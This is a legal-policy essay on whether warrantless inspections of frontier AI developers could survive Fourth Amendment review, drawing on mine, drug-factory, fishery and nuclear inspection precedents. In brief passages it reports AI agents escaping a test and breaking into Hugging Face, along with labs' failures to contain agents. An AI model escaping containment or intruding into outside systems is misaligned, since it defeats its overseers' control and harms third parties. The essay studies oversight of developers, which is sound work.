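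None of this is close to becoming law. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that Amodei's proposals have been received coldly outside Anthropic. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027 and have promised to make AI a priority, but one academic Stanton interviewed expected the Trump administration to veto whatever they passed.

### Severe harm and a handful of companies

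Few legal scholars have asked whether the exception for closely regulated industries could cover AI developers, and the nearest work mostly addresses other questions. Lu examines whether the government may make cloud companies monitor their customers. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) analyses legal challenges to AI regulation under the First Amendment, administrative law and the Fourteenth Amendment. The Congressional Research Service (2026) reviewed AI and the Fourth Amendment in two contexts, the first being police access to people's chatbot conversations. Most of the argument about inspecting developers must therefore draw on cases about other industries.

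Supporters of closely regulated status would start with the harm that AI could do. Frontier developers have already supplied some evidence of the "clear and significant risk" that the Supreme Court mentioned in *Patel*. Within a few weeks in 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute all disclosed serious failures to contain AI agents, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *LawAI Partners With CSIS Wadhwani AI Center* (2026). The agents that broke into Hugging Face had escaped from a test. The danger can therefore arise inside the developer's own systems before the public has a product, and a regulator who looked only at products would find out too late.

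The industry is also small, with roughly five frontier labs by the Institute for Security and Technology's count. A statute covering five companies would not threaten the warrant rule the way the power to inspect nearly every workplace did in Barlow's. These companies also employ lawyers who track legislation, so they would know about an inspection law from the day it passed. Relying too heavily on that knowledge would bring back the fiction of consent, however, because a company that understands a law may still object to it.

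*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, Carnegie Endowment, 2025) argues that frontier AI laws should apply to large developers rather than to particular models or uses. It compares this approach with financial services and insurance, where risky products change quickly and the law often regulates the company that sells them. Regulating developers this way would help the government show that the industry is closely regulated, because a court could see exactly which businesses the rules covered.

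The AI industry's youth does not prevent frontier development from counting as closely regulated. In *Donovan v. Dewey* (1981), which upheld warrantless inspections of a stone quarry, the Supreme Court said it would be absurd if new and dangerous industries such as nuclear power could never be inspected without a warrant simply because their regulation was recent. But nuclear power was already heavily regulated by then. Congress has not written such rules for AI, and AI's danger cannot substitute for them.

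The Tenth Circuit uses much the same four factors as the Fifth Circuit did for doctors, according to a summary from the Animal Legal & Historical Center. Under these factors, the case for treating frontier AI as closely regulated is strong on the potential threat to the public and modest on similar schemes elsewhere, because California and New York have them. It is weak on the other two factors, because the rules for frontier AI are thin and officials have no tradition of warrantless visits to AI developers.

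### Paperwork and general-purpose technology

In *Patel*, the Supreme Court held that hotels are not closely regulated, partly because the rules they faced were so ordinary. AI developers would find that argument harder to make, because ordinary companies do not have to publish a plan for preventing their products from causing a catastrophe. A better argument would be that the special rules for AI developers consist mostly of paperwork. Producers of sexually explicit films made a similar argument successfully in the Third Circuit.

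Google, a frontier AI developer, has already argued for a narrow exception. Its brief in *Patel* contended that the exception did not cover hotels and that the police inspections would fail the *Burger* test even if it did. The Court agreed on both points. Google presumably filed the brief because, like hotels, it holds records about many customers.

Businesses are still making this argument in newer industries. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce told the Second Circuit in its *Wheely USA Inc. v. New York* brief that a trial judge had read the exception too broadly in a case involving a ride-hailing company. An inspection law for AI would attract similar briefs from companies that have never trained a model, since a broad ruling could affect them next.

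A different problem is that AI is general-purpose. Gun dealers all sell guns, but the same AI model may write software for a bank and summarise medical notes. If closely regulated status applied to the technology itself, it might spread to much of the economy. The Hawley and Blumenthal bill, for example, defines a developer to include anyone who "substantially modifies" a covered system for use in commerce, so a hospital that heavily adapted a powerful open model could fall into the same legal category as OpenAI.

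A fixed computing threshold also covers more companies as chips get cheaper. The bill would let the Secretary of Energy propose a new definition, but Congress would have to approve it. This requirement protects companies from a sudden expansion of the category, though an outdated threshold could keep drawing in smaller companies until Congress acted.

Having closely regulated customers does not make an AI developer closely regulated. Hospitals and banks follow many rules, some of which affect the software they use. But a hospital's rules give its software supplier no reason to expect inspectors at its own offices. Technology companies that enter a regulated trade themselves are in a different position. *Curing Administrative Search Decay* (Hans 2018) uses Uber and Airbnb as examples and observes that the law on administrative searches appears at first glance to support government demands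 for their data. A frontier developer that ran its own clinics might face a similar demand, but only for the clinics' data.

A legislature can answer most of the general-purpose objection by defining frontier development narrowly. In the charter-boat case, the Fifth Circuit treated a similarly narrow group of boats as its own industry. But a narrow definition would make it harder to point to a history of inspections. New York could describe car junkyards as a new branch of the junk trade and rely on that trade's history, whereas frontier AI development has no obvious parent industry with a record of inspections. The closest is ordinary software, and officials have not traditionally inspected software companies without warrants.

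### Can one statute create the status and authorise the search?

If Congress declared AI developers closely regulated and authorized warrantless inspections on that basis, but imposed no other close regulation, it would be avoiding the warrant rule by declaring that the rule did not apply. In *Thompson*, the lobster case, the Cato Institute warned in its brief that Fourth Amendment protections must not weaken as regulation expands.

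The Supreme Court recognised a similar danger in *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), a case about telephone records. It imagined the government announcing on national television that officials would enter homes without warrants. People might then stop expecting privacy at home, but the Court said that their lowered expectations would not settle what the Fourth Amendment protects. The example undermines any theory that notice alone is enough. It applies less neatly to businesses, because the Court has repeatedly allowed regulation to reduce the privacy they can expect.

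The Court has also let legislatures combine regulation and inspection, as Congress did in the gun and mine statutes. So Congress could probably regulate frontier AI and authorize warrantless inspections in a single statute, without having to regulate for a generation first.

Those statutes would still have regulated their industries without the inspections. Gun dealers would still need licences and have to keep sales records, and mine operators would still have to meet safety standards. If a bill contains little besides inspection clauses, it relies on the inspections themselves to make the industry closely regulated, which is what Justice Brennan accused New York of doing with junkyards. The Hawley and Blumenthal bill does only a little better. Without its demands for materials, developers would still have to take part in testing, but they would have no standard to meet.

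Amodei's plan would pass this check much more easily. Companies would still have to assess risks and pass tests before the government let them proceed, and would still face limits on using one model to build the next.

Even when a state has a complete licensing and inspection statute, judges must still examine the industry themselves to decide whether it is closely regulated, as the Tenth Circuit (2024) made clear in the Kansas dog trainers' case. Kansas required licensees to meet housing standards, submit to routine inspections, and make the premises available within 30 minutes of an inspector's arrival. The trial judge dismissed the couple's lawsuit. The appeals court rejected their claim that the 30-minute rule violated their right to travel, but sent the case back for a decision on whether the business was closely regulated and, if so, whether warrantless inspections were reasonable.

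The Fifth Circuit's emphasis on past warrantless searches creates a circularity of its own, because an industry cannot build up a history of lawful warrantless inspections until a court allows the first one. Congress could reduce the problem by starting with safety standards and inspections under administrative warrants, then adding warrantless access later. New York waited six years to add inspections to its junkyard law. But six years is a very long time in AI, and lawmakers who fear an imminent disaster are unlikely to choose this gradual approach.

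### The First Amendment objection

AI developers could also object that models and research are forms of expression. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. They discuss *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of State*, a 1990s case about a programmer who needed a government licence to publish his encryption program. The trial judge treated software as speech. The Ninth Circuit did not extend that protection to object code, which instructs a machine instead of communicating with people. The decision does not bind other courts, but weights seem closer to object code than to a research paper.

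The usual First Amendment argument against censorship does not directly apply to an inspector who copies weights, because copying does not stop anyone from publishing. The argument matters more for the rules that would make the industry closely regulated. Mark and Scher expect courts to allow a licensing system for releasing models, provided that it has proper procedural safeguards. They are much less confident that courts would let the government classify AI research as secret, since it would have to show that publication threatened public safety directly, immediately and irreparably. Congress would therefore be in a stronger legal position if it regulated models and computing hardware rather than what researchers may write.

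Speech law could also weaken existing disclosure rules. Lu argues that the government can probably require a cloud company to report objective facts, such as the computing power a customer used. A duty to judge whether a customer's model could serve malicious purposes is more doubtful, because it compels an opinion. California and New York require developers to assess catastrophic risks, which also takes judgement. Developers may have a weaker objection, because they understand their own models better than a cloud company understands its customers' models. But if they won, they would face even less regulation than they do now, which would weaken the argument that they are closely regulated.

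The First Amendment objection is strongest when inspectors want to read what people have written. In *Zurcher v. Stanford Daily* (1978), the Supreme Court allowed police with a warrant to search a student newspaper for photographs, but said that courts must apply the warrant requirements with "scrupulous exactitude" where the First Amendment may protect the materials. A developer would cite that case against a warrantless search of research notes or staff messages. The case would be much harder to apply to chips, security settings or logs of how much computing a training run used.

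### Today's law, licensing and the largest training runs

Inspectors would have trouble finding a statute that authorizes them to inspect a frontier developer without a warrant or the company's consent. Adding an inspection clause to SB 53 would provide that authority, but the clause would depend on safety plans that the companies wrote themselves. The Ninth Circuit, which covers California, may be more willing than the Fifth to treat frontier AI development as closely regulated, since it has accepted massage businesses as closely regulated. However, it relied on a long history of regulating massage, and SB 53 is barely a year old.

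A licensing regime would give the government a much better argument that frontier AI development is closely regulated. Mark and Scher suggest three templates. The Federal Aviation Administration approves both an aircraft's design and its manufacture, the Food and Drug Administration supervises a drug through several stages of development, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires a permit to build a reactor and a licence to run it. An AI agency could similarly require approval before a company began a large training run, released a model's weights or opened the model to customers. A company that needed government permission at each stage would have good reason to expect close supervision.

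The regime might take a while to become that strict. Mark and Scher warn that agencies write rules slowly compared with the pace of AI progress, and that courts would expect Congress to authorise major new powers clearly. If Congress created a licence and left all the standards to an agency, inspections might begin before the agency had finished any of them. The threshold argument would be stronger if Congress wrote some basic requirements into the statute itself, such as protecting weights from theft and testing models during training. I expect most appeals courts would accept a regime like that. The Fifth Circuit is the most likely exception because of its interest in past searches.

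Congress could instead regulate only the largest training runs. *Certified Safe* (2024), a design for licensing frontier AI, points out that only a few data centres can handle such runs and proposes random or routine audits to catch unlicensed runs. The design relied on an executive order, later revoked by Trump, that required data centres to report their location and capacity to the government, so Congress would have to create its own register. This approach would set a clear boundary that excludes a university training a small model or a hospital adapting someone else's.

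A narrow law covering only training runs would still need demanding rules, because an industry with only five companies can still be lightly regulated. If the law set security and testing standards for those runs, it would probably be the easiest kind of AI inspection law to defend on the threshold question of whether the industry is closely regulated. But inspectors could lose their authority once training ended, just as employees started using the model inside the company. Congress could extend the law to internal use, provided it also regulated that use closely.

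## Whether inspections would need to be unannounced

Even if Congress regulated frontier AI development closely, warrantless inspections would still have to meet the three conditions of the *Burger* test. The first, a substantial government interest, should be easy to meet. Preventing the theft of a dangerous model, or accidents worse than the Hugging Face break-in, is at least as good a reason to regulate as New York's aim of stopping the trade in stolen car parts.

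The second condition is that warrantless inspections must be necessary to enforce the rules. The government would have to show that inspectors need surprise and that getting a warrant would spoil it. In *Biswell*, the Supreme Court thought surprise essential for gun inspections because dealers could move guns quickly. An AI developer can hide some evidence much faster than a dealer can move guns, but some other evidence is very hard to hide. Experience in other industries also suggests that surprise matters a great deal in some settings and very little in others.

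### Warnings at a coal mine

On April 5, 2010, an explosion at the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. Federal law already forbade anyone to give advance notice of a mine inspection, but *Fatal Underground Mine Explosion* (Page, Watkins and colleagues), the federal investigation report, found that the mine's staff routinely gave it. When inspectors drove onto the property, a security guard alerted a dispatcher, who called the crews underground by radio or phone to warn them before the inspectors reached them.

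While an inspector was on the way, the crews fixed what they could, and managers redirected air to the section the inspector was heading to, which left less air for miners working elsewhere. If a crew could not correct a hazard in time, the foreman shut the section down so that the inspector would not see it in production. The company also kept a second set of books, which listed hazards missing from the official record. A jury later convicted the mine's head of security of lying to investigators about the warnings.

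The miners could have told inspectors about all this and had a legal right to request an inspection, but nobody at the mine had complained to the agency since June 2006. Miners told Page and colleagues that they expected to lose their jobs if they complained. An agency that visits only after a tip may therefore receive no tips about the worst workplaces.

Keeping the inspections secret would not necessarily have prevented the explosion. Inspectors made 40 spot inspections between January 2009 and the disaster, on top of the regular quarterly ones. In fiscal year 2009 they issued more orders for the most negligent kinds of violation at the mine than at any other coal mine in the country. They found many violations but seldom saw how the mine ran on an ordinary day.

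The warnings continued elsewhere after the disaster. International Coal News reported that two weeks later, officials inspected 57 mines in a special campaign and found illegal warnings in at least two cases. At four other mines, inspectors took over the phone lines before anyone could warn of their arrival. In March 2012 the U.S. Department of Labor was still complaining that advance notice was too common and the penalties too weak to deter it.

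Taking over the phones would not stop word of an inspection from spreading at an AI developer. Hundreds of engineers may be able to stop a computing job from a laptop, some of them from home, and one message from the reception desk could reach them all.

### Drug factories in India

The U.S. Food and Drug Administration (FDA) usually inspects American drug factories without notice, but for years it gave foreign factories weeks or months to prepare. Eban (2019), an investigative journalist, describes the first surprise visit by the agency's India office, in January 2014, to a factory owned by Ranbaxy, then India's largest drug company. The FDA had planned the visit for a Monday, but an official feared that the date had leaked and moved it to Sunday. The investigators found dozens of workers backdating training, cleaning and laboratory records to prepare for the next day's inspection, along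 with a notebook listing the documents they still had to forge.

On other visits, inspectors found a bird infestation at a supposedly sterile plant, and a laboratory with perfect paperwork for samples that did not exist. According to Eban, the share of inspections ending in the FDA's most serious finding rose by almost 60 per cent under the programme. An increase of that size would take a share of 10 per cent to about 16 per cent.

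That figure is weaker evidence than it looks. There was no comparison group, and the FDA changed other things at the same time. For example, it stopped letting drug companies arrange its investigators' travel, which had included golf outings and trips to the Taj Mahal. The rate of serious findings also depends heavily on which factories the agency visits. Across all FDA drug inspections, it rose from 13 per cent in 2019 to 30 per cent in 2021, according to GAO, Congress's audit office. By then the pandemic had stopped most routine visits, and a larger share of the remaining ones followed up a specific concern. The notebook of documents to forge is better evidence because it directly shows how the staff used their advance warning.

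The FDA ended the programme in the summer of 2015. Eban writes that the agency gave no explanation at the time and suggests that it was under political pressure to approve more cheap drugs. The agency later told GAO that, among other reasons, the programme had lacked a proper protocol and criteria for evaluating the results.

A second pilot, which began in March 2022, has a better design. The FDA plans about 250 unannounced and 250 announced inspections in India and China, and will compare their findings and costs. By May 2024 it had begun 110 of the unannounced inspections, and officials expected the full evaluation to take several more years. The pilot counts inspections with up to 72 hours' notice as unannounced, which may be short notice for a factory but would be very long for a computer system.

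In May 2025 the FDA decided to expand unannounced foreign inspections. It gave no results from the pilot in its announcement, but said that foreign inspections had found serious deficiencies more than twice as often as domestic ones, even though the foreign companies had advance warning. Inspections with notice can therefore still be useful, because some problems are too big to hide in eight weeks and some companies don't try to hide theirs.

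Unannounced inspections also have drawbacks. The FDA still announces some domestic inspections so that the right records and staff will be available. In the first phase of the second pilot, investigators arrived at one factory that had gone out of business and another whose staff said they were not ready for an inspection. An inspector who arrives unannounced at an AI developer could find that the only engineer who understands the training logs is away.

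### Fish markets and hospitals

The mine and drug factory cases don't show how much of an inspection's effect comes from surprise. *FDA's lack of onsite inspections may have compromised drug quality, study says* (Eglovitch, 2023) describes an analysis, led by the economist Emily Cuddy, of inspections from 2012 to 2022. The analysis suggests that drug quality may have suffered when the FDA paused its visits during the pandemic. Since the FDA had announced most of its foreign inspections before the pause, even visits with notice probably do some good. Measuring what surprise adds requires comparing predictable and unpredictable visits.

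*Slippery Fish* (Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak, 2022) made that comparison in Chile, which bans the sale of hake, an overfished species, every September. Chile's fisheries agency let the researchers randomly choose which street markets it would inspect in September 2015 and when. Of 106 groups of fish sellers, 23 got no visits, 39 got visits on a fixed schedule and 44 got visits on changing days. People posing as shoppers then tried to buy hake.

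Visits on a fixed schedule cut the share of stalls selling hake by 6 percentage points compared with no inspections, a difference that could be due to chance. Unpredictable visits cut it by 19 points, and the difference between the two schedules was statistically significant. Sellers facing the fixed schedule had learned when inspectors came and sold their hake at other times. This is probably the best evidence that surprise itself changes behaviour, though it covers only one month and a business very unlike AI.

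The sellers found other ways around the ban. Some hid hake in a cooler behind the stall. Others put it on ice and said it was from August, before the ban, and inspectors seldom fined them. An AI developer could try something similar by splitting one large training run into several that each fall below a legal threshold.

More frequent visits did not clearly work better than less frequent ones, cutting sales by 7 points rather than 16. The difference could be due to chance, but Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak suspect that sellers who were visited more often learned the inspectors' weaknesses sooner.

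A Danish trial found no benefit from unannounced inspections. Ehlers, Simonsen and colleagues (2017), in *Unannounced versus Announced Hospital Surveys*, randomly assigned 23 public hospitals to announced or unannounced visits. All 23 expected inspectors on a known date, but inspectors arrived about three months early at 12 of them. The inspectors checked 113 indicators of quality and safety. The hospitals with unannounced visits met the standards 0.6 percentage points less often, a difference well within the range of chance.

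However, the hospitals had little reason to prepare, because Ehlers and colleagues had agreed that the results would stay private and not affect accreditation, the official approval that a hospital meets quality standards. When accreditation depends on the results, hospitals can behave differently. *The impact of hospital accreditation on quality measures* followed one hospital whose performance rose steeply before its inspection and dropped immediately afterwards. Australia now requires short-notice assessments for all hospitals, and *Evaluating the Impact of Short-Notice Accreditation Assessment on Hospitals’ Patient Safety* gives 48 hours as an example of short notice.

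Together, the trials suggest that surprise matters when failing an inspection is expensive and preparing for it is easy. Both would often be true of a frontier developer, because a failed inspection could delay a product worth billions of dollars and some of the preparation would take only a few keystrokes.

### What a developer could hide, and how fast

The argument for surprise therefore depends on the kind of evidence that inspectors want. The times in this table are rough estimates, not measurements.

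| Evidence | Time needed to hide or change it | What could reveal it anyway |
|---|---|---|
| A training run in progress | Minutes to stop it | The cloud provider's usage records |
| Which model is answering the inspector's questions | Minutes or less to substitute another | A digital fingerprint of the model, recorded earlier |
| The developer's own logs | Minutes to delete them, perhaps days to forge a consistent set | Copies held by someone else |
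| Chips, or tampering with them | Days or weeks for a large number | Serial numbers, cameras and random checks |
| Past power use | Very hard to change if the utility has measured it | The utility's records |
| A large data centre | Practically impossible | Satellite images and suppliers' documents |

Inspectors have little need to arrive unannounced for the last three rows. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) deals with treaties between countries, but many of its methods would work on companies. Infrared images from satellites or aircraft could help find undeclared data centres, as could documents from the firms that supply their specialised equipment. Inspectors could visit during construction to check that nobody was building a hidden room for extra chips. Security cameras, which data centres already have, could show whether anyone had moved or opened the chips. Training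 that a developer spreads over many small sites is a harder case, because none of the sites stands out.

Inspectors of AI chips can also announce the date of a visit without revealing which chips they will check. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes limiting inspections to the largest clusters and checking randomly chosen chips or racks for tampering with their monitoring equipment. Such checks would protect trade secrets because inspectors would not need to see what the chips were computing.

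An announced inspection can still detect tampering if the developer doesn't know which racks will be checked. Suppose a developer has tampered with 1 per cent of the racks in a very large data centre. An inspector who checks 100 racks at random has a 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63 per cent, chance of finding at least one tampered rack. Checking 300 raises this to 95 per cent. To be safe, the developer would have to repair every tampered rack, so surprise matters only if the developer can do that before the visit.

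For the first two rows of the table, by contrast, even a surprise visit may be too slow. If staff can stop a training run in three minutes, they can do it while the inspector is signing in at reception, whether or not the inspector has a warrant. The only reliable way to catch this is with a record that already exists when the inspector arrives and that the developer cannot alter.

Unannounced inspections are most useful for evidence that takes hours or days to hide, such as logs that a company has to rewrite without introducing contradictions. Workers at the Ranbaxy factory needed at least a weekend to forge their paper records. A frontier developer could probably forge its logs faster, since its own models are good at producing plausible text and data, but the false logs would still have to match the cloud provider's bills and what the staff remembered.

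### The odds of catching a violation

A simple calculation shows what random visits can achieve. Suppose a developer breaks a rule for *d* days of the year, for example by running an undeclared model, and inspectors come on *n* random days. One visit misses the violation with probability 1 − *d*/365. If the visits are independent, all of them miss it with that probability multiplied by itself *n* times. The chance of catching the violation at least once is therefore:

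1 − (1 − *d*/365)ⁿ

| Length of violation | Four visits a year | Twelve visits a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 1% | 3% |
| 30 days | 29% | 64% |
| 90 days | 68% | 97% |

Quarterly visits would have a 29 per cent chance of catching a month-long violation. Raising that to 90 per cent would take 27 visits a year. Quarterly visits could still deter violations if the penalty were severe, because a company that would ignore that chance of a small fine may not risk the same chance of a ruinous one.

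The formula assumes that the violation falls within the year, that each visit is equally likely to happen on any day, and that an inspector who arrives during the violation always notices it. The last assumption is the least realistic. If inspectors notice only half the time, the chance of catching a 30-day violation falls to about 15 per cent with four visits and 40 per cent with twelve. If staff can always hide the evidence before the inspector reaches it, the chance is zero however many visits there are.

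Hiding evidence can still disrupt a violator's work. A developer that had to stop an illegal training run for three days around each of twelve announced visits would lose 36 days of training. The company at Upper Big Branch likewise lost some coal production when it shut down a section of the mine. Announced visits can therefore discourage a violation if interrupting it causes large losses, even if inspectors never catch it.

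Good records may help more than extra visits. Suppose the same 30-day violation leaves a trace in a log that the developer cannot alter and must keep for another 90 days. Inspectors could discover the violation on any of 120 days instead of 30. If visits continue at the same rate into the next year, four would catch it about 80 per cent of the time, which is more often than twelve would without the log. The visits would not need to be unannounced, because the developer could not alter the log after learning of them.

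A cap on the number of visits would also let a developer know when it could not be inspected. If the law allowed exactly four visits a year and the fourth happened in September, the developer would know that no one could inspect it again until January. Setting a minimum number of visits but no maximum would avoid this problem.

### Reports, subpoenas and evaluators

Congress could require developers and cloud companies to report computing use automatically, and that record would make surprise less important. The reports could give only the number of chips in use and the hours they ran, with nothing about the model. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, caution that many of the ideal technical tools for checking such claims were not yet feasible. They think that physical inspections of data centres can often fill the gap, and that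 their methods could also apply to the regulation of companies. On that view, the case for inspections would weaken as the tools improved, so a court might decide differently in 2030 than in 2026.

Constant reporting can be as intrusive as a visit. The trackers on Maine's lobster boats recorded the boats' locations even when their owners took them on personal trips. Reports can also be false, as the Indian laboratory's records were, so someone still has to check a sample.

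A regulator should be ready to show that false reports are a real problem, which the government could not do in the charter-boat case. Congress might have the same difficulty with AI developers, because it has no record like the FDA's of announced inspections that failed.

A subpoena works well for documents a company is unlikely to destroy. Agencies can already use subpoenas on frontier developers, as the Federal Trade Commission did with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026. But a subpoenaed company learns exactly what the government wants and has time to destroy it before responding. An agency can reduce this risk by subpoenaing the cloud provider, which has less reason to protect the developer and keeps its own records of computing use. However, those records will not include what the developer's employees wrote to each other about a dangerous test result.

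For an AI developer, the nearest equivalent to guarding a hotel register, which *Patel* allowed, would be making a sealed copy of the relevant logs. An inspector would copy them onto a drive that nobody could open until a judge had ruled. The company could still object to the inspection and would lose only the chance to edit the logs first. It might also object to the copying itself, which goes further than guarding a register, so a statute would have to authorise it clearly.

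Evaluators who work inside the company, as Amodei has proposed, would make staging harder, because staff can tidy up for one visit much more easily than they can keep up a pretense every working day. But evaluators who stay for a long time may become too friendly with the people they are supposed to check. The head of the FDA's India office thought that company-arranged trips had left its investigators "captive and compromised". The government could reduce that risk by paying the evaluators itself and moving them between companies.

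Companies can also let outsiders in voluntarily. In October 2026 METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, reported gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its internal AI agents after testing it with the company's agreement. This is evidence that outsiders can find problems without forced entry. But a company can end voluntary access whenever it wants, and access is limited to terms the company accepts, as after the Hugging Face break-in. A developer with something serious to hide could refuse altogether.

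### Surprise with a warrant

The alternative that supporters of warrantless inspection will find hardest to argue against is an *ex parte* warrant, which a judge issues without telling the company. JURIST's *Supreme Court rules police need warrant to see hotel guest lists* (2015) reports that *Patel* left police free to make surprise inspections with such warrants. An inspector of AI developers could do the same if they got the warrant before the visit. An inspector who sought a warrant only after the developer refused the inspection would give it hours to change its logs.

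Inspecting frontier AI developers would take fewer warrants than inspecting New York's junkyards, where the usual objection that inspectors would need too many made some sense. In New York, one police division inspected five to ten businesses a day, or well over a thousand in a working year. There are only about five frontier developers, so monthly visits to each would take 60 warrants a year. Even monthly visits to 50 data centres would take 600. A judge could issue these warrants based on a published inspection plan.

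Requiring a warrant would increase the risk of leaks only slightly, because a judge and a clerk add little to the number of people who already know about the visit. The leaks in India came from the FDA's own office staff. Delay is a stronger objection. If an employee reports that colleagues are deleting logs, an hour spent on a warrant may be too long. But the Fourth Amendment already allows officials to act without a warrant in some emergencies, so the risk of delay does not justify making routine inspections warrantless.

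A court could still uphold a warrantless programme if it followed the lenient approach to necessity in the quarry case and *Burger*. In *Patel*, though, the U.S. Supreme Court counted the availability of *ex parte* warrants against the city. A judge who followed that reasoning would probably accept that AI inspectors sometimes need to arrive unannounced, and then ask how much getting a warrant would hinder them.

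The government's best argument, as with guns and junkyards, would be that inspections need to be very frequent. If inspectors had to check the logs every day, or work permanently inside a data centre, getting a separate warrant for each check would serve no purpose.

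## What an AI inspection statute would have to specify

Under the third condition of the *Burger* test, a statute that allows inspections without a warrant must provide an adequate substitute for one. Owners must be able to tell that a search is lawful and how far it may go, and inspectors must face limits on its time, place and scope. Congress and federal agencies have written inspection rules for guns, nuclear reactors, dangerous pathogens and chemical weapons. These rules differ, and those for chemical weapons retain a warrant requirement.

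### Guns, reactors, pathogens and chemicals

The gun statute that the Supreme Court upheld in *Biswell* let officials inspect dealers at all reasonable times. Congress has since tightened it. Title 18 of the U.S. Code now lets officials check a dealer's record-keeping without a warrant or suspicion only once in any 12-month period, with a few exceptions, such as looking up a gun that they have traced to the dealer in a criminal investigation. Otherwise they need a warrant, and must show a magistrate reasonable cause to believe that someone has broken the gun laws and that the evidence is on the premises.

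The cap limits how often inspectors come, but the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) generally gives no notice of its inspections, which happen during business hours and can extend to off-site storage. A dealer who has had the year's visit can expect no other that year unless a gun from the shop turns up in a criminal investigation. An AI statute could similarly cap routine visits but lift the cap after a serious incident.

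The nuclear statute is much vaguer. Section 161o of the Atomic Energy Act authorises inspections "as may be necessary to effectuate the purposes of this Act", and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) sets the details by regulation. It has inspectors working full-time at every reactor site. Under NRC rules, the company must give them "immediate unfettered access, equivalent to access provided regular plant employees", once they have identified themselves and passed the usual security and radiation checks. The company must also make sure its employees and contractors do not announce an inspector's arrival or presence to others at the plant.

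"Unfettered" access has limits. NRC guidance lets a company require training or an escort for an inspector if it requires the same of regular employees who are still getting to know the site. The agency also announces most visits by outside teams so that the company can prepare, but resident inspectors do their daily work unannounced.

Utilities resisted some of this when the NRC was setting up the programme in the late 1970s. They mostly complained about having to provide a free office, but Florida Power & Light also argued that the access rule violated the Fourth Amendment. Davis (1979), in *Amendments to 10 CFR 50 and 70 to Provide for On Site*, answered for the agency's staff that licence holders had consented to inspections in advance, and that nuclear power fell within the exception for pervasively regulated businesses. The first answer is the implied consent theory and has the same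 weaknesses. The second is better, but an AI regulator could use it only after Congress had imposed comparable rules on developers.

These terms may change. The NRC's *General information* on its 2026 licensing framework keeps unfettered access for inspectors, but *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (Hale, 2026) reports that in September the agency proposed broad changes to its licensing and oversight rules, including those for existing plants.

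Laboratories that hold dangerous pathogens face the most open-ended inspection power of the four. Under the *Inspection Checklist for Inspections* of their regulator, the Federal Select Agent Program, they must let officials inspect any site where they do regulated work, without prior notification, and inspect and copy any records relating to that work. The provision does not limit the hours or frequency of inspections, but it applies only to sites and records connected to regulated work, which keeps inspectors out of a university's other laboratories.

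By contrast, the law that carries out the Chemical Weapons Convention requires the government to get a warrant if a plant's owner refuses an inspection. International inspectors, accompanied by federal officials, visit American plants to check that nobody is making banned weapons. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 22—Foreign Relations and Intercourse*, the government must first give the owner written notice stating the type of inspection, why it chose the site, when the visit will begin and who is coming. The owner can then withhold consent "for any reason or no reason".

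An administrative warrant is enough for a routine inspection. The U.S. Code requires a judge to issue one promptly if the government's affidavit states, among other things, the purpose of the visit, the areas and documents to search, the earliest start and latest finish, and how officials selected the plant. For most kinds of plant, the affidavit must also show that the site has not had more than one routine inspection that calendar year. If another country has accused a plant of violating the treaty, the government needs a criminal search warrant based on probable cause. That warrant must list any data and computers that inspectors may examine or seize.

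Congress kept the warrant requirement when it regulated chemical weapons, even though they are surely as dangerous as anything in a junkyard. But that law covers a very broad group of businesses, many of which make ordinary industrial chemicals, and treaty inspections depend less on surprise. An AI statute might cover a narrower group of businesses, and its inspections might depend more on surprise.

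### Observers on the tuna boats

None of these laws settles how long an inspector may stay. The closest court decision is the Ninth Circuit's *Balelo v. Baldridge* (1983), about government observers who lived on tuna boats for months at a time.

In the eastern Pacific, yellowfin tuna swim beneath porpoises, so captains caught the tuna by setting their nets around the porpoises. Many of the porpoises drowned, and more than 600,000 died in the two years before Congress passed a law to protect them in 1972. Under a regulation in force from 1981, captains who wanted a permit had to carry an observer on any trip the government chose. The captains accepted the observers as scientists but objected to the government using the observers' data to punish captains.

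The Ninth Circuit upheld the regulation. It doubted whether watching an open deck was a search, but assumed it was and found an adequate substitute for a warrant. Owners received a calendar of observer trips and a statement of the main rules in advance, so they had time to ask a court to review a particular trip. Under the 1981 manual, the captain, owner, observer and an official met before departure to agree on what the observer would do. Observers recorded data on standard forms and could not add their opinions. The regulation gave them no right to search anyone's belongings or living quarters.

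Many of these limits came from the agency's field manual, which the industry could read, rather than from the statute. This suggests that Congress need not put every detail in a statute. But limits in a manual protect developers less, since the agency can rewrite it.

Judge Nelson voted for the government but called the search "overwhelmingly intrusive". She accepted it only because ships at sea are so hard to reach, the threat to the porpoises was so grave, observers could report only on porpoises, and there was no other way to enforce the law. If the case had been weaker in any respect, she would have voted the other way. Judge Ferguson, dissenting, objected that the government was installing an agent in the temporary home of 14 to 18 fishermen for two or three months.

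Ferguson's objection mostly does not apply to an evaluator at a developer's office, who would go home at night. Nelson's conditions are harder to meet, because inspectors can reach an office or a data centre on any day and automatic logs might replace some of an observer's work. An evaluator with an ordinary employee's account could also read far more than an observer's porpoise counts.

The government had good evidence that it needed the observers, because boats with an observer reported different numbers of porpoise deaths than boats without one. An AI agency could look for the same kind of evidence by placing evaluators at some sites first and comparing reports from those sites with reports from the others.

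*Balelo* also predates *Burger* and *Patel*, and it was an easier case than a surprise inspection because it involved notice and a chance of court review. A statute that placed evaluators inside companies would do well to copy the observers' forms and published manual rather than rely on calling the evaluators "observers".

### Two drafts

Two invented provisions show what the third condition requires of an AI statute. The first is short:

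> Any federal official may inspect any AI system at any time, wherever it is, together with any related records.

The second is longer:

> 1. *Developers and sites.* A covered developer is a company that has trained an AI model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or has begun to. It must register every site, including rented sites, where it trains such a model, stores its weights or runs it for its own staff.
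> 2. *Inspectors.* Only inspectors trained and cleared by the Secretary may carry out inspections. They must show identification.
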